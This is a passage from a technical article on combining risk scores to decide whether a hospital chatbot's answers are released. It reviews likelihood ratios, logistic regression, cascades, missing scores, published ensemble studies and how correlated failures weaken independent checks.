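The natural logarithms of the ratios sum to 1.50 for answer A and 2.09 for answer B. Multiplying the product of the ratios by the odds before any check, here 1 to 9, gives odds of 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, or probabilities of 33% and 47%. Answer B now looks riskier than A, the reverse of the ranking from both the maximum and noisy-or.

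This order depends on the independence assumption. If the disagreement score adds no information beyond the entailment score, answer B's last ratio should be 1, and its probability falls to 26%, below A's.

The assumption also fails for answer A, because the label "bad" covers two kinds of output. Most bad outputs in this example are wrong, and a few are insulting. A good entailment score lowers the product because wrong answers seldom have one, but insulting answers often do, since their facts may be right. Multiplying the scores doesn't account for this difference, so the leaflet's support is wrongly counted as evidence that the answer isn't insulting.

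If the likelihood ratio is correct for all four scores together, no other rule based on those scores can do better than a cutoff on that ratio. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general result in 1933. Suppose the hospital is willing to hold 5% of good outputs and wants to catch as many bad ones as possible. Each combination of scores uses up part of the 5%, depending on how common it is among good outputs, and catches some share of the bad ones. The likelihood ratio is the share of bad outputs caught divided by the share of good outputs held. The best rule holds the combinations with the highest ratios first and stops at 5%. Swapping any of these for a combination with a lower ratio would catch fewer bad outputs for the same number of good ones held.

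The hospital will rarely know that ratio. If each of four scores has ten bands, there are 10,000 combinations, and 1,000 bad outputs can't fill them. Treating the checks as independent reduces this to 40 bands, but introduces the errors just described. Even the ratio for a single band can be unreliable. With 1,000 labelled outputs instead of 10,000, the toxicity ratio of about 30 would be estimated from six bad outputs and two good ones, and one more good output in that band would cut it by a third. The ratios can also change when the hospital updates its leaflets or replaces the model.

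### Logistic regression

Logistic regression needs less data because it assumes a simple formula for the probability p that an output is bad:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + Σ b_k r_k.

A program chooses the coefficients b that best fit the labelled outputs. The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds, which equals the logarithm of the prior odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. So the regression approximates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by a weighted sum of the scores. If that approximation is accurate, ranking outputs by the sum works as well as ranking them by the true ratio. Because the program fits all the coefficients together, it can split the weight of a warning between two checks whose scores rise and fall together.

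Suppose the fit gives b₀ = −4.5 and coefficients of 1, 5, 5 and 3, in the order of the table. The probability of being bad is then 0.50 for answer A and 0.20 for answer B. With a threshold of 0.30, the system holds A and releases B. However, good scores on some checks can still offset a bad score on another. If answer A had no risk on the three checks other than toxicity, its probability would fall to 0.27 and the system would release it, including the insult.

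The labelled outputs must include enough examples of each fault. If only six of them are insults, the estimate of the toxicity coefficient will be very imprecise. An operator can instead keep toxicity as a separate veto and fit the regression to the other scores.

*Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate design called UniCR. The description is useful, but the paper is weak evidence that the design works because it is an unreviewed preprint with placeholder e-mail addresses for most of its authors.

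UniCR collects between 8 and 32 numbers for each answer. They include:

- the probability the model assigned to its own words
- the spread of several sampled answers
- the share of claims that the retrieved passages support, with separate entailment and contradiction scores
- results from tools, such as whether generated code passes its tests

A logistic regression or a small neural network, which the paper calls a calibration head, turns these scores into a probability that the answer is correct. Training penalises both wrong probabilities and a high expected calibration error (ECE). The system releases the answer if the probability reaches a threshold. If the probability is too low and the passages support few of the claims, the system may search once more and recompute it. When the system refuses to release an answer, it gives a reason, such as contradictory evidence, based on the feature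 that contributed most.

### Cascades

A cascade runs the checks one at a time, usually starting with the cheapest. After check k, the system releases the output if r_k < a_k, holds it if r_k > b_k, and otherwise runs the next check. If check k costs c_k and a share q_k of outputs is still undecided after it, the average cost is

c₁ + q₁c₂ + q₂c₃ + q₃c₄.

Suppose the toxicity and retrieval checks take 1 unit of compute each, entailment takes 8, and disagreement takes 50 because it needs five more answers. Running all four takes 60 units per output. If the first three checks settle 70% of outputs, the average is at most 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 25 units. With a toxicity limit of 0.50, the system would hold answer A after the first check and could skip the others.

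The hospital should be more careful about releasing early. A low toxicity score isn't evidence that the advice is right, so the system should never release an answer on that score alone. Early release is reasonable only if the early check detects the same faults as the checks it replaces. Setting the two cut-offs for each check also requires labelled outputs, and for later checks these should be the kinds of output that reach them.

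*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a cascade in which a language model first judges an answer without retrieved passages. If the model is too uncertain, the system retrieves passages and the model judges again. If it is still too uncertain, the system gives no verdict. Across four sets of questions, retrieval lowered the model's uncertainty on 68% to 85% of items but raised it on 14% to 29%. The increases were most common where passages were only partly relevant or sources disagreed. Because retrieval can raise uncertainty, the second stage needs its own threshold.

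In *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, Joshi and Rudow (2026) built a cascade of agents that imitates a hospital's compliance department and checks whether a chatbot's reply might encourage self-harm. A "worker" agent labels the reply one, three or five times as safe, unsafe or uncertain. If most of the labels are "safe", the reply passes. Otherwise, a triage agent sends it to an agent that considers business and social risks or to one that considers the law, and cases that remain uncertain go to a person. All the agents run on GPT-5, with different instructions.

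The system outputs a label and a record of which agents processed the case, rather than a combined score. Staff can use the record to find the agent responsible for a mistake. However, the legal agent never receives a reply that the worker agent classifies as safe, so the cascade may release a medically harmless reply that breaks a privacy law.

Joshi and Rudow tested the design on 112 examples, 44 of them unsafe. With one label per agent, it sent an average of 0.2 cases to a person, compared with 17.2 for a single agent, and accuracy rose from 70% to 88%. Most of that rise seems to come from counting cases sent to a person as errors. The number of unsafe replies labelled safe, which matters more to a hospital than accuracy, rose from 0.2 to 1.0 per run, but the test was too small to show whether that difference is real.

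### Putting the scores on one scale

Subtracting a similarity from 1 gives a score that rises with risk, but doesn't make it comparable with a toxicity score. If the similarities of the hospital's answers all fall between 0.60 and 0.95, the retrieval risk can never exceed 0.40. This check then can't trigger a veto at 0.50, and it has less influence on an average than its weight suggests.

An operator can stretch the range. For a similarity s, the new risk score is

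r = (0.95 − s) / (0.95 − 0.60).

Answer A's similarity of 0.90 becomes a risk of 0.14, and answer B's similarity of 0.70 becomes 0.71. Their plain averages were both 0.25 and are now 0.26 for A and 0.35 for B. With the same threshold of 0.30, the system still releases A but now holds B. Rescaling one score without changing how it ranks the outputs leaves its AUROC unchanged, but it can change how the combined score ranks them. Separate vetoes avoid this problem if the operator converts the thresholds too. Likelihood ratios also avoid it, because they depend only on how common a score is among bad and good outputs.

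Another option that needs no labels is to convert each score to a percentile, the share of past outputs that scored lower. This works badly for toxicity, because nearly all of a hospital's answers are polite. If most of them score between 0 and 0.03, a harmless 0.02 could become 0.80. With labels, an operator can replace each score with the share of similar-scoring outputs that were bad, which puts every check in the same unit.

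The scale can also change after an update. AWS offers two versions of its grounding check, which can give the same response different scores. AWS advises customers to test their thresholds on their own data before switching.

*MAPLE-Guard* sets any score below 0 to 0 and any score above 1 to 1, which is reasonable for scores that it computes by fixed rules. But a language model that returns 7 has probably used a ten-point scale, and setting its answer to 1 would turn a formatting mistake into an extreme score. Zeloni and colleagues correct out-of-range scores only if they fall between −0.01 and 1.01. They treat anything further out as an error and send the case to a person.

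### When a score is missing

If the search returns no passage, the retrieval and entailment checks have nothing to work with. Suppose this happens to answer B, which leaves a toxicity score of 0.02 and a disagreement score of 0.33. The combined score now depends on how the software fills the gap:

| Treatment of the two missing scores | Plain average | Decision at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as 0 | 0.09 | release |
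| Average the two remaining scores | 0.18 | release |
| Count them as 1 | 0.59 | hold |

With either of the first two treatments, answer B looks safer with no evidence than it did with weak evidence, when it scored 0.25. Zeloni and colleagues forbid this. Their gate blocks an answer if required passages are missing, and it never fills in a missing value or approves an answer for which no check returned a result.

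Some answers don't need a passage, though. If a patient writes "thank you", the assistant can reply "you're welcome" without consulting a leaflet. Zeloni and colleagues leave out the score for support from the passages when a turn is purely conversational. Google's service makes a similar decision for each claim, and Google Cloud's *Method*, its technical reference, specifies that a claim judged not to need checking should have no score. The hospital's software has to record whether a score is missing because the check was unnecessary or because it failed. It should also keep a sample of the claims marked as not needing a check, since a model may mislabel a medical claim.

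A fitted rule can use a failed search as evidence. For logistic regression, the operator adds a variable that is 1 if the search found no passage and 0 otherwise, and the regression estimates how much riskier answers without a passage are. With likelihood ratios, "no passage" becomes another band, with its own share of the bad outputs and of the good ones. Both methods need enough labelled answers from failed searches.

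### What the number should predict

A fitted rule learns to predict what its labels record. If staff mark each output only as good or bad, the rule estimates the probability that an output has a fault. This labelling takes one judgement per output, but it ignores how harmful each fault is, and common faults influence the fit more than rare ones.

Staff can instead record separately whether the answer is wrong and whether it could hurt the patient. The system can then estimate

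P(harm) = P(error) P(harm | error) + P(no error) P(harm | no error).

Suppose answer B has a 40% chance of being wrong. If half of errors about this medicine cause harm and correct answers cause none, answer B has a 20% chance of causing harm. Answer A is probably correct, so nearly all its risk comes from the second term. The system could therefore send answer B to a nurse and rewrite answer A's tone.

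Separate targets require more labels, particularly for rare harms. Staff can add harmful examples to the labelled set, but the fitted probabilities will then be too high until staff correct them for the true frequency of harm.

UniCR predicts only correctness and has no toxicity feature, so it would probably release answer A. For long answers, its training label is the average entailment probability of the claims, with contradicted claims counted as 0, rather than a person's judgement. The earlier answer about preparing for a colonoscopy would get a label of 0.82, or 0.72 if the detector classified the invented rule about blood thinners as a contradiction. UniCR also uses entailment scores as features, so for long answers it learns to predict one entailment score partly from others. If the leaflet is out of date, the label and the features will be wrong in the same way, so the fitted probability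 will still look accurate.

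## Does a combined score catch more bad outputs than its best single part?

A combined score requires the hospital to run every check on every answer and, if the rule is fitted, to label outputs. The hospital could instead use those labels to find its best single check and switch off the others. Combining is worth the extra work only if it separates bad answers from good ones better than that check does.

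### The most thorough test

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) compares single scores with combinations for four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The nine datasets were two of maths problems, two of factual questions, one of reading comprehension, two of programming tasks, and two in which the model writes a paragraph about a river or an edible mushroom. A bad output was a short answer that didn't match the reference answer, a program that failed its tests, or a claim in a paragraph that the subject's Wikipedia article didn't support. Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the short answers and the claims. Two people rechecked 400 of the short answers and agreed with its grades 98.8% and 96.2% of the time.

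Each short answer received 19 scores. Some came from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, some from how well ten further answers agreed with the first, and some from the model's evaluation of its own answer. The last group includes P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is true. Several of the agreement scores use an NLI model to compare the language model's answers with one another, but none of the 19 scores compares an answer with a document.

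The researchers split each dataset at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and repeated this 25 times. On the training part they fitted a weighted average, a logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees (a random forest and gradient boosting). They merged the two programming sets, which left 32 settings, one for each pairing of a model with a type of task. In 30 of them, the best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score. The gains for short answers were:

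| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath (maths) | −0.007 | +0.058 | +0.014 | +0.032 |
| OpenR1-Math (maths) | +0.041 | +0.066 | +0.008 | +0.040 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | +0.042 | +0.053 | +0.052 | +0.056 |
| HotpotQA (facts from two passages) | +0.004 | +0.034 | +0.034 | +0.027 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | +0.015 | +0.018 | +0.036 | −0.002 |

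Thirteen of the 20 gains were between 0.02 and 0.07, and the average was 0.03. For programs and for claims in paragraphs, the gains were between 0.01 and 0.04. Even the best combination had an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.74 on the claims, which is a poor result for a hospital whose assistant writes paragraphs. It would put a supported claim and an unsupported one in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time.

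### Was the comparison fair?

Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single score by its AUROC on the test data. An operator can't do that, because it would have to know which outputs were bad before choosing the score. The researchers point this out and conclude that combining would help at least as much in practice. However, their figure for the combination is also the best of four methods in each setting, judged on the same test data, so both figures are too optimistic. The single score's figure is probably inflated more, because it is the best of up to 19 candidates.

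Choosing one method in advance and using it everywhere can remove the combination's advantage. Logistic regression is the obvious choice because the researchers recommend it as the default. In their full results, rounded to two decimals, it beats the best single score in 25 of the 32 settings, ties in five and loses in two. Its average gain is about 0.02 instead of 0.03. The finding still holds, but an operator with one fixed method should expect fewer wins than 30 out of 32.

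The 95% intervals around these figures, mostly ±0.01 or ±0.02, are probably too narrow as well. The 25 splits reuse the same questions (1,000 for each short-answer dataset), so the intervals mainly reflect variation between splits and much less of the variation that new questions would add.

A better argument for combining is that the best single score changes from one kind of question to another. These are the AUROCs for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

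| Questions | P(True) | Entailment between sampled answers | Logistic regression on all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| OpenR1-Math | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| DROP | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

P(True) is the best score for maths but one of the weaker ones for short facts, so an operator who chose it after testing on maths problems would do badly on SimpleQA. The regression is close to the best score on every row. This consistency may matter more to a hospital than a gain of 0.02 on any one kind of question, because it gets questions about doses, parking and test results through the same channel.

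The full combination is steadier than P(True) alone but needs more computation. P(True) takes one extra call to the model, while the combination also needs ten extra answers and the comparisons between them. For a service that answers only maths problems with Gemini 2.5 Flash, P(True) alone would be a sensible choice.

### How many labels, and from where?

The weighted average usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers. Logistic regression needed 200 to 300 in most of the short-answer settings, and sometimes 400 to 500. The tree methods often needed 300 to 500. Chauhan and colleagues cite Bakman and colleagues (2025), in whose study linear combinations beat the best single method with as few as 100 labelled answers.

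Finding the best single score also takes labelled outputs, so labelling isn't really extra work created by combining scores. But the number of bad outputs in the labelled set matters as well as its size, and that number depends on the error rate, which varies widely. GPT-4o-mini got 92% of SimpleQA questions wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 6% of HotpotQA questions wrong. If the hospital's assistant also errs on 6% of questions, 200 labelled answers will include about 12 bad ones, which is very few for fitting the weights of four checks.

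The researchers also fitted combinations on one dataset and tested them on a related one, for example fitting on one set of maths problems and testing on the other. The best transferred combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings, tied in two and lost in three. Transfer never lowered AUROC by more than 0.03 compared with fitting on the new dataset. Here too, the researchers chose the best of the four methods by its test result.

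These changes are mild, so a hospital that fits its weights on questions about colonoscopies might reasonably reuse them for questions about gastroscopies. The study doesn't test whether the weights still work on a very different subject or on another model's answers. A hospital would need them to work on another model's answers whenever it replaced the model behind its assistant.

### When more scores don't help

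A combined score can do worse than one of its parts even when the fitting method could have matched that part. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted average had an AUROC of 0.80, while P(True) alone had 0.86. Giving P(True) all the weight would have given 0.86 too, so the search must have missed better weights. The software tried 1,000 sets of weights, which isn't many for 19 scores. The random forest reached 0.90 with the same scores.

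In one case, adding scores seems to have made the combination worse. On HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a combination of scores that need only the text of the answers had an AUROC of 0.857. After the researchers added scores that need word probabilities, the best combination had 0.822. These two figures may not be strictly comparable. The best single text-only score had an AUROC of 0.828, but the best single score of any kind had only 0.818. Both figures can't come from the same test, because the full set of scores includes the text-only ones. That mismatch of 0.010 could account for part of the drop of 0.035. The model also got only about 70 of the 1,000 questions wrong, so each test portion contained about 21 bad answers, and a few of them could change the AUROC noticeably.

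In the other 19 short-answer settings, the full set did better than the text-only set, by up to 0.117. Leaving out the word probabilities lowered performance by about 0.03 on average, as much as the whole gain from combining. Chauhan and colleagues describe text-only combinations as nearly as effective as full ones, mainly because they beat the best single text-only score in 19 of 20 settings. That seems too generous, given the average loss and the fact that text-only combinations beat the best single score of any kind in only ten settings. Many commercial services don't provide word probabilities, and an operator who uses one should expect less from combining than the headline result suggests.

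Combinations that used only word-probability scores did worst, beating their best single score in only 11 of 20 settings. All six of these scores are calculated from the same probabilities in one answer, so each adds little to the others.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), is less favourable to combining scores. It used GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to answer six sets of 1,000 questions, with 15 extra answers per question, and combined the scores in an average with tuned weights. Bouchard and Chauhan write that the combination typically surpasses its parts, but on Gemini's answers it ranked first or second by AUROC on only four of the six sets.

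They also report F1, which balances the share of released answers that are correct against the share of correct answers that are released. By this measure, the weighted average beat the best single score on one of the six sets (0.62 against 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems), tied on two and lost on three. The largest loss was on PopQA, 0.49 against 0.53. The comparison favours the single scores, because the best of ten was chosen for each set using the test data. Still, an operator who had guessed the best single score for each set in advance would have gained nothing from combining on five of the six.

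Bouchard and Chauhan report in a footnote that combining scores with logistic regression did worse than most of the single scores. A year later, they and a third colleague recommended it as the best default. The later study used newer models and more scores, which may explain the reversal, but the reversal is still a good reason for an operator to test any recommended method on its own data.

### What a gain in AUROC is worth

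An AUROC gain of 0.05 means the score correctly orders 50 more of every 1,000 pairs of one good and one bad answer. A hospital needs to know how many fewer bad answers reach patients. The studies mostly don't report this, but we can estimate it by assuming a distribution for the scores.

Let b be the share of answers that are bad. Assume that the risk scores of good answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (stretched beyond the 0 to 1 scale for convenience), and that the scores of bad answers follow the same curve moved up by a distance d. The AUROC then determines the distance,

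d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a release threshold of t, the system releases a share Φ(t) of the good answers and Φ(t − d) of the bad ones, so

coverage = (1 − b) Φ(t) + b Φ(t − d),

and the second term is the share of all answers that are both bad and released.

GPT-4o got 22% of the DROP questions wrong, so b is 0.22. The best single score had an AUROC of 0.715 and the best combination had 0.767, which give distances of 0.80 and 1.03. Releasing 80% of answers requires a threshold of 1.06 for the single score and 1.14 for the combination. The second term is then 0.132 for the single score and 0.119 for the combination. The table gives the same estimate for three settings, as the number of bad answers among the 800 released out of 1,000.

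| Setting | AUROC, single and combined | Holding 200 at random | Best single score | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, DROP | 0.715, 0.767 | 176 | 132 | 119 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenR1-Math | 0.832, 0.898 | 64 | 28 | 18 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 0.737, 0.771 | 56 | 36 | 32 |

Most of the benefit comes from having one good score. In the first row, the single score removes 44 bad answers and combining scores removes another 13. In the second row, which has the largest gain in the short-answer table, combining removes ten of the remaining 28, which a hospital would want. In the third row, it removes four of the remaining 36. Whether removing four more bad answers per 1,000 justifies ten extra model calls per question depends on what those answers are about.

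No score can make up for a model that is usually wrong. GPT-4o answered only 27% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so if a system released 800 of 1,000 such answers, at least 530 would be wrong even if the score ranked them perfectly.

Real scores don't follow bell curves. Agreement scores are especially far from one, because many questions get the same answer every time and so receive the same score. At a given coverage, a score with a higher AUROC can release more bad answers than one with a lower AUROC, as Hamidieh and colleagues found on TruthfulQA. The estimates show roughly how large the benefit is, but the hospital should count the bad answers released in its own test.

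### Choosing an answer or correcting an agent

Some systems combine models to produce a better answer, which is a different use from deciding whether to release one. Dey, Merugu and Kaveri (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion*, describe a method that asks several models the same question and keeps the answer with the highest value of

A_k (1 − u_k),

where A_k is model k's accuracy on a labelled sample and u_k is its uncertainty about this answer. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time but has an uncertainty of 0.40 about a fasting question, and another is right 70% of the time and has an uncertainty of 0.20. Their values are 0.48 and 0.56, so the system keeps the second model's answer.

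Dey and colleagues tested this with six small open models. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, their method's accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 70.2% for the best rival method for reducing errors. They report a relative gain of 8%, which is about six percentage points. The models' answers differ in ways the method can use. On 11% of the TruthfulQA questions, Alpaca was right and Mistral, the most accurate of the six, was wrong.

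The result depended heavily on the quality of the uncertainty score. With semantic entropy, the method did worse than the best rival on all three datasets, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell to 66.4%. The best number of models was three, four or five, depending on the dataset, and accuracy fell sharply beyond that. A weak part can therefore make this kind of combination less accurate, even though the formula gives less weight to inaccurate models.

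These figures measure the accuracy of the chosen answer, not how well the method detects bad outputs. The method also always gives an answer, even when every model is uncertain about the fasting question. The patient would then see the least uncertain answer, so the hospital would still need a release threshold.

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied when to interrupt an agent with advice, a decision closer to rewriting a held output. The agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as operating simulated phone apps or buying a product in a simulated shop. At each step, a monitor uses 14 uncertainty scores to decide whether to interrupt. A classifier that used all 14 scores detected failed tasks on the app benchmark with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for a Gemma-based agent and 0.71 for a Qwen-based one.

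To find out when interrupting helps, the researchers reran the agents from every step with four kinds of correction, about 82,000 reruns in all. On tasks the agent would otherwise have completed, interrupting at a random step lowered the completion rate by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. The scores that best detected failure were not the best at finding the step where a correction would help. P(True) was among the worst detectors of failure for Gemma, but it was the most consistent guide to where to interrupt.

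The monitor's training labels made a large difference. With Gemma on the app benchmark, the agent completed 69.0% of tasks without a monitor. It completed 69.3% when Li and colleagues trained the monitor to predict failure and applied it to finished runs, and 73.4% when they used the same 14 scores but trained it to predict how much a correction would help. For the hospital, a score that predicts bad answers well may therefore still be a poor guide to which answers the system should rewrite. Rewriting can also make a good answer worse, so staff should check what happens to good answers that the system holds by mistake.

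In 12 settings, Li and colleagues compared monitors trained on all 14 scores with monitors trained on one family of scores. The model's evaluation of its own work was the best single family in nine of the 12 settings. The monitor trained on all 14 scores was never more than 1.2 points behind the best single-family monitor. As in the question-answering results, combining scores protected against choosing the wrong family but did not always beat the best one.

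### Combining judges of harm

All the combinations so far aim to detect wrong answers or failed tasks. Luo and Laban (2025), in *DialogGuard*, tested combinations of verdicts on harmful replies, which is closer to the toxicity check. The harms were privacy violations, discrimination, manipulation, psychological harm and insults. For each harm, Luo and Laban took 200 replies that human annotators had labelled as risky and 200 that they had labelled as safe. Three language models judged them in four ways:

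- A single judge scores the reply once.
- A pair of judges works in sequence. The second reads the first one's score and reasons before it gives its own, and the result is a weighted average of the two.
- Two debaters argue that the reply is risky or safe, and a judge scores the debate several times.
- One judge scores the reply 10, 20 or 40 times with some randomness, and the majority decides.

Luo and Laban also ran a plain NLI classifier that estimates whether a reply fits a description of the harm. The next table gives the results for insults with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The false-alarm rates follow from the study's accuracy and recall, because half of the replies were safe.

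| Method | Insults caught | Safe replies flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 91% | 31% | 0.80 |
| Pair of judges | 95% | 32% | 0.83 |
| Debate | 100% | 60% | 0.82 |
| 40 votes | 91% | 31% | 0.80 |
| NLI classifier | 79% | 18% | 0.86 |

Forty votes from the same judge did no better than one. Luo and Laban list voting among the best options in their abstract, but in their results they describe its gains as marginal, which fits the figures better. Repeated votes from one model, like repeated samples, tend to share its mistakes.

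The debate caught every insult but also flagged 60% of the safe replies. For psychological harm, it flagged 83% of the safe replies. A hospital that blocked every reply flagged by such a debate would hold back most of its harmless advice.

For insults, the paired judges' AUROC was higher than a single judge's by 0.13 with DeepSeek, 0.12 with Qwen and 0.03 with GPT-4o-mini. Across privacy, manipulation, insults and psychological harm, the pair had the higher AUROC in nine of 12 comparisons. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties. A single judge uses only three levels, so many replies get the same score, and averaging two scores separates some of them. But accuracy on insults also rose, from 78% to 86% with DeepSeek, so the second judge was probably correcting mistakes too. It could do so because it examined the first judge's reasons instead of just adding a second vote.

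With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the classifier ranked insults better than any of the combinations. It also ranked manipulative replies best, with an AUROC of 0.92 versus 0.84 for the best combination of judges. But at the threshold the researchers used, it flagged about 79% of the replies that weren't manipulative. An operator who looked only at accuracy would have discarded the best available score when it only needed a different threshold.

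In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) found a case where combining models didn't help. They tested how well automatic systems sort 516 posts from a suicide support forum into four levels of severity, from a general mention of suicide to an attempt. They measured macro F1, which averages the F1 of the four levels so that a rare level counts as much as a common one. The best commercial moderation service scored 0.395. A single language model with a prompt that defined each level in clinical terms scored 0.562, and simple aggregation of several agents did not improve on that score.

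For this task, a clear definition of harm helped more than extra models did. The moderation service separated high from low severity well, with an F1 of 0.86, but it put too many posts in the most severe level. If a hospital's toxicity check doesn't define what patients should not read, adding that definition might help more than adding judges.

The study doesn't test decisions about a model's output, because the posts came from users. The psychiatrist who wrote the prompt also labelled all the posts. He wrote the prompt first, but it presumably reflects his own way of separating the levels. Two other psychiatrists checked 20 of the posts and never differed from his labels by more than one level.

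### The four checks together

None of these six studies tests retrieval support, entailment, toxicity and disagreement in one score. The three that measure wrong answers or wrong choices between answers use no retrieved documents and no toxicity score. The monitor for agents uses only uncertainty scores, and the two studies of harm don't test whether a reply is correct. UniCR, described in the previous section, comes closer but has no toxicity check.

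We can't fill this gap by adding up the separate results. The combinations that worked best used different signs of the same fault, a wrong answer. Disagreement between a model's answers may reveal an error that its word probabilities don't, but a toxicity score can't reveal a wrong dose. Retrieval could also change how useful the other scores are. Soudani and colleagues found that passages in the prompt lower many uncertainty estimates. Weights that worked without retrieved passages may therefore be wrong when passages are added.

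Even a study that did test all four checks could miss what matters if it reported only one AUROC. AUROC averages over all the bad outputs, so a rare fault hardly affects it. Suppose 95% of the hospital's bad answers are wrong and 5% are insulting, and a score without the toxicity check has an AUROC of 0.80 for the wrong answers and 0.50 for the insults. Its overall AUROC is

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.785.

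Suppose that adding toxicity raises the AUROC for insults to 0.95 but lowers it for wrong answers to 0.78, because it adds some noise. The overall figure becomes 0.95 × 0.78 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.789. The score has gone from useless to excellent at finding insults and become slightly worse at finding wrong answers, but the overall figure has barely changed.

The hospital would therefore have to run its own test and count wrong answers and harmful ones separately. It should choose its best single check and its best combination on one set of labelled answers, then compare them once on another set, at a coverage its nurses can support. The test also has to be large. If the true difference were 13 bad answers in 1,000, as it was for GPT-4o on DROP, a test with 200 answers would show a difference of two or three on average, which chance could easily produce or hide.

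## How independent are the checks?

An operator who runs four checks hopes that one will catch what another misses, which works only if they miss different outputs. Suppose each of the hospital's checks has its own veto and misses 20% of bad outputs. A bad output then reaches the patient only if all four miss it. If the misses were independent, the share that gets through would be

0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

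Now suppose that 5% of bad outputs fool all four checks for a shared reason. Each check still misses 20% overall, so it must miss 15.8% of the rest. If the misses are independent among the rest, the share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁴ = 0.051, or 5.1%.

Out of 1,000 bad outputs, 51 would reach patients instead of one or two, which is about thirty times as many. Testing each check by itself wouldn't reveal the difference, because every check misses 20% in both cases. The 5% of bad outputs that all the checks miss would still get through even if the checks improved on the other 95%, so that improvement would hardly help.

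### Misses on bad outputs

The correlation between checks' verdicts over all outputs can be a badly misleading measure of their dependence, because two good checks should agree most of the time. The following table compares two invented pairs of checks on 1,000 outputs, 100 of them bad. Each check misses 20 of the bad outputs.

| | Good outputs flagged by mistake | Correlation over all outputs | Bad outputs that both miss |
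|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | none | 0.78 | 4 |
| Second pair | 200 by each check, never the same ones | 0.01 | 20 |

For safety, only the last column matters. The checks in the first pair miss bad outputs independently, so both miss only 4% of them (20% of 20%), even though the pair looks redundant. In the second pair, the second check catches nothing that the first one missed, although their different false alarms make them look unrelated.

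A toxicity check misses nearly every polite wrong answer, so at most three of the hospital's checks are useful against wrong answers. Even if those three missed independently, 0.8% of wrong answers (0.2³) would get through. Mixing faults can also hide dependence. If half the bad outputs are wrong and half are insulting, a perfect entailment check and a perfect toxicity check each miss 50% of them. Together they miss none, whereas independent checks with the same miss rates would miss 25%. This is another reason to count wrong answers and insults separately.

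### One leaflet, four passes

If the search returns last year's leaflet, an answer that repeats its outdated advice can pass both the retrieval and entailment checks, because they read the same passages. It can also pass the disagreement check, because the system generates the five extra answers from the same leaflet. If the answer is polite, it can pass the toxicity check too, so a single outdated file can cause all four checks to miss the error.

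Checks that share software can also fail together. The NLI model that tests entailment may also group the sampled answers for the disagreement check. If it tends to miss the word "unless", it may classify "stop the tablets" as entailed by "do not stop the tablets unless the unit tells you to". It may then group an answer that includes the condition with one that omits it, which hides the disagreement.

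Agents can share training data, a base model or a prompt. If the prompt tells every agent that the patients are adults, they may all recommend an adult dose for a child. An operator may also use one language model as the judge for several checks, because one model is simpler to maintain than several. A confident tone that sways this judge can raise the scores for support, politeness and agreement together.

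### Programs written separately

Software engineers also hoped for independent failures in N-version programming, where several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's output is used. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

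The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of tests. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, more than one would fail on about 126 tests. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the comparison. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and handled only zero. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so they can't be explained by a common teacher.

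About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove individual faults more easily than shared ones. The hospital could face the same problem, because staff will learn about errors that at least one check flags but may never learn about those that pass all four.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But their original conclusion concerned one program, and they claimed only that voting may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it was useless.

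Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written in three programming languages by five AI coding agent systems. More than one program failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake, which appeared across languages and companies, was to compute the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

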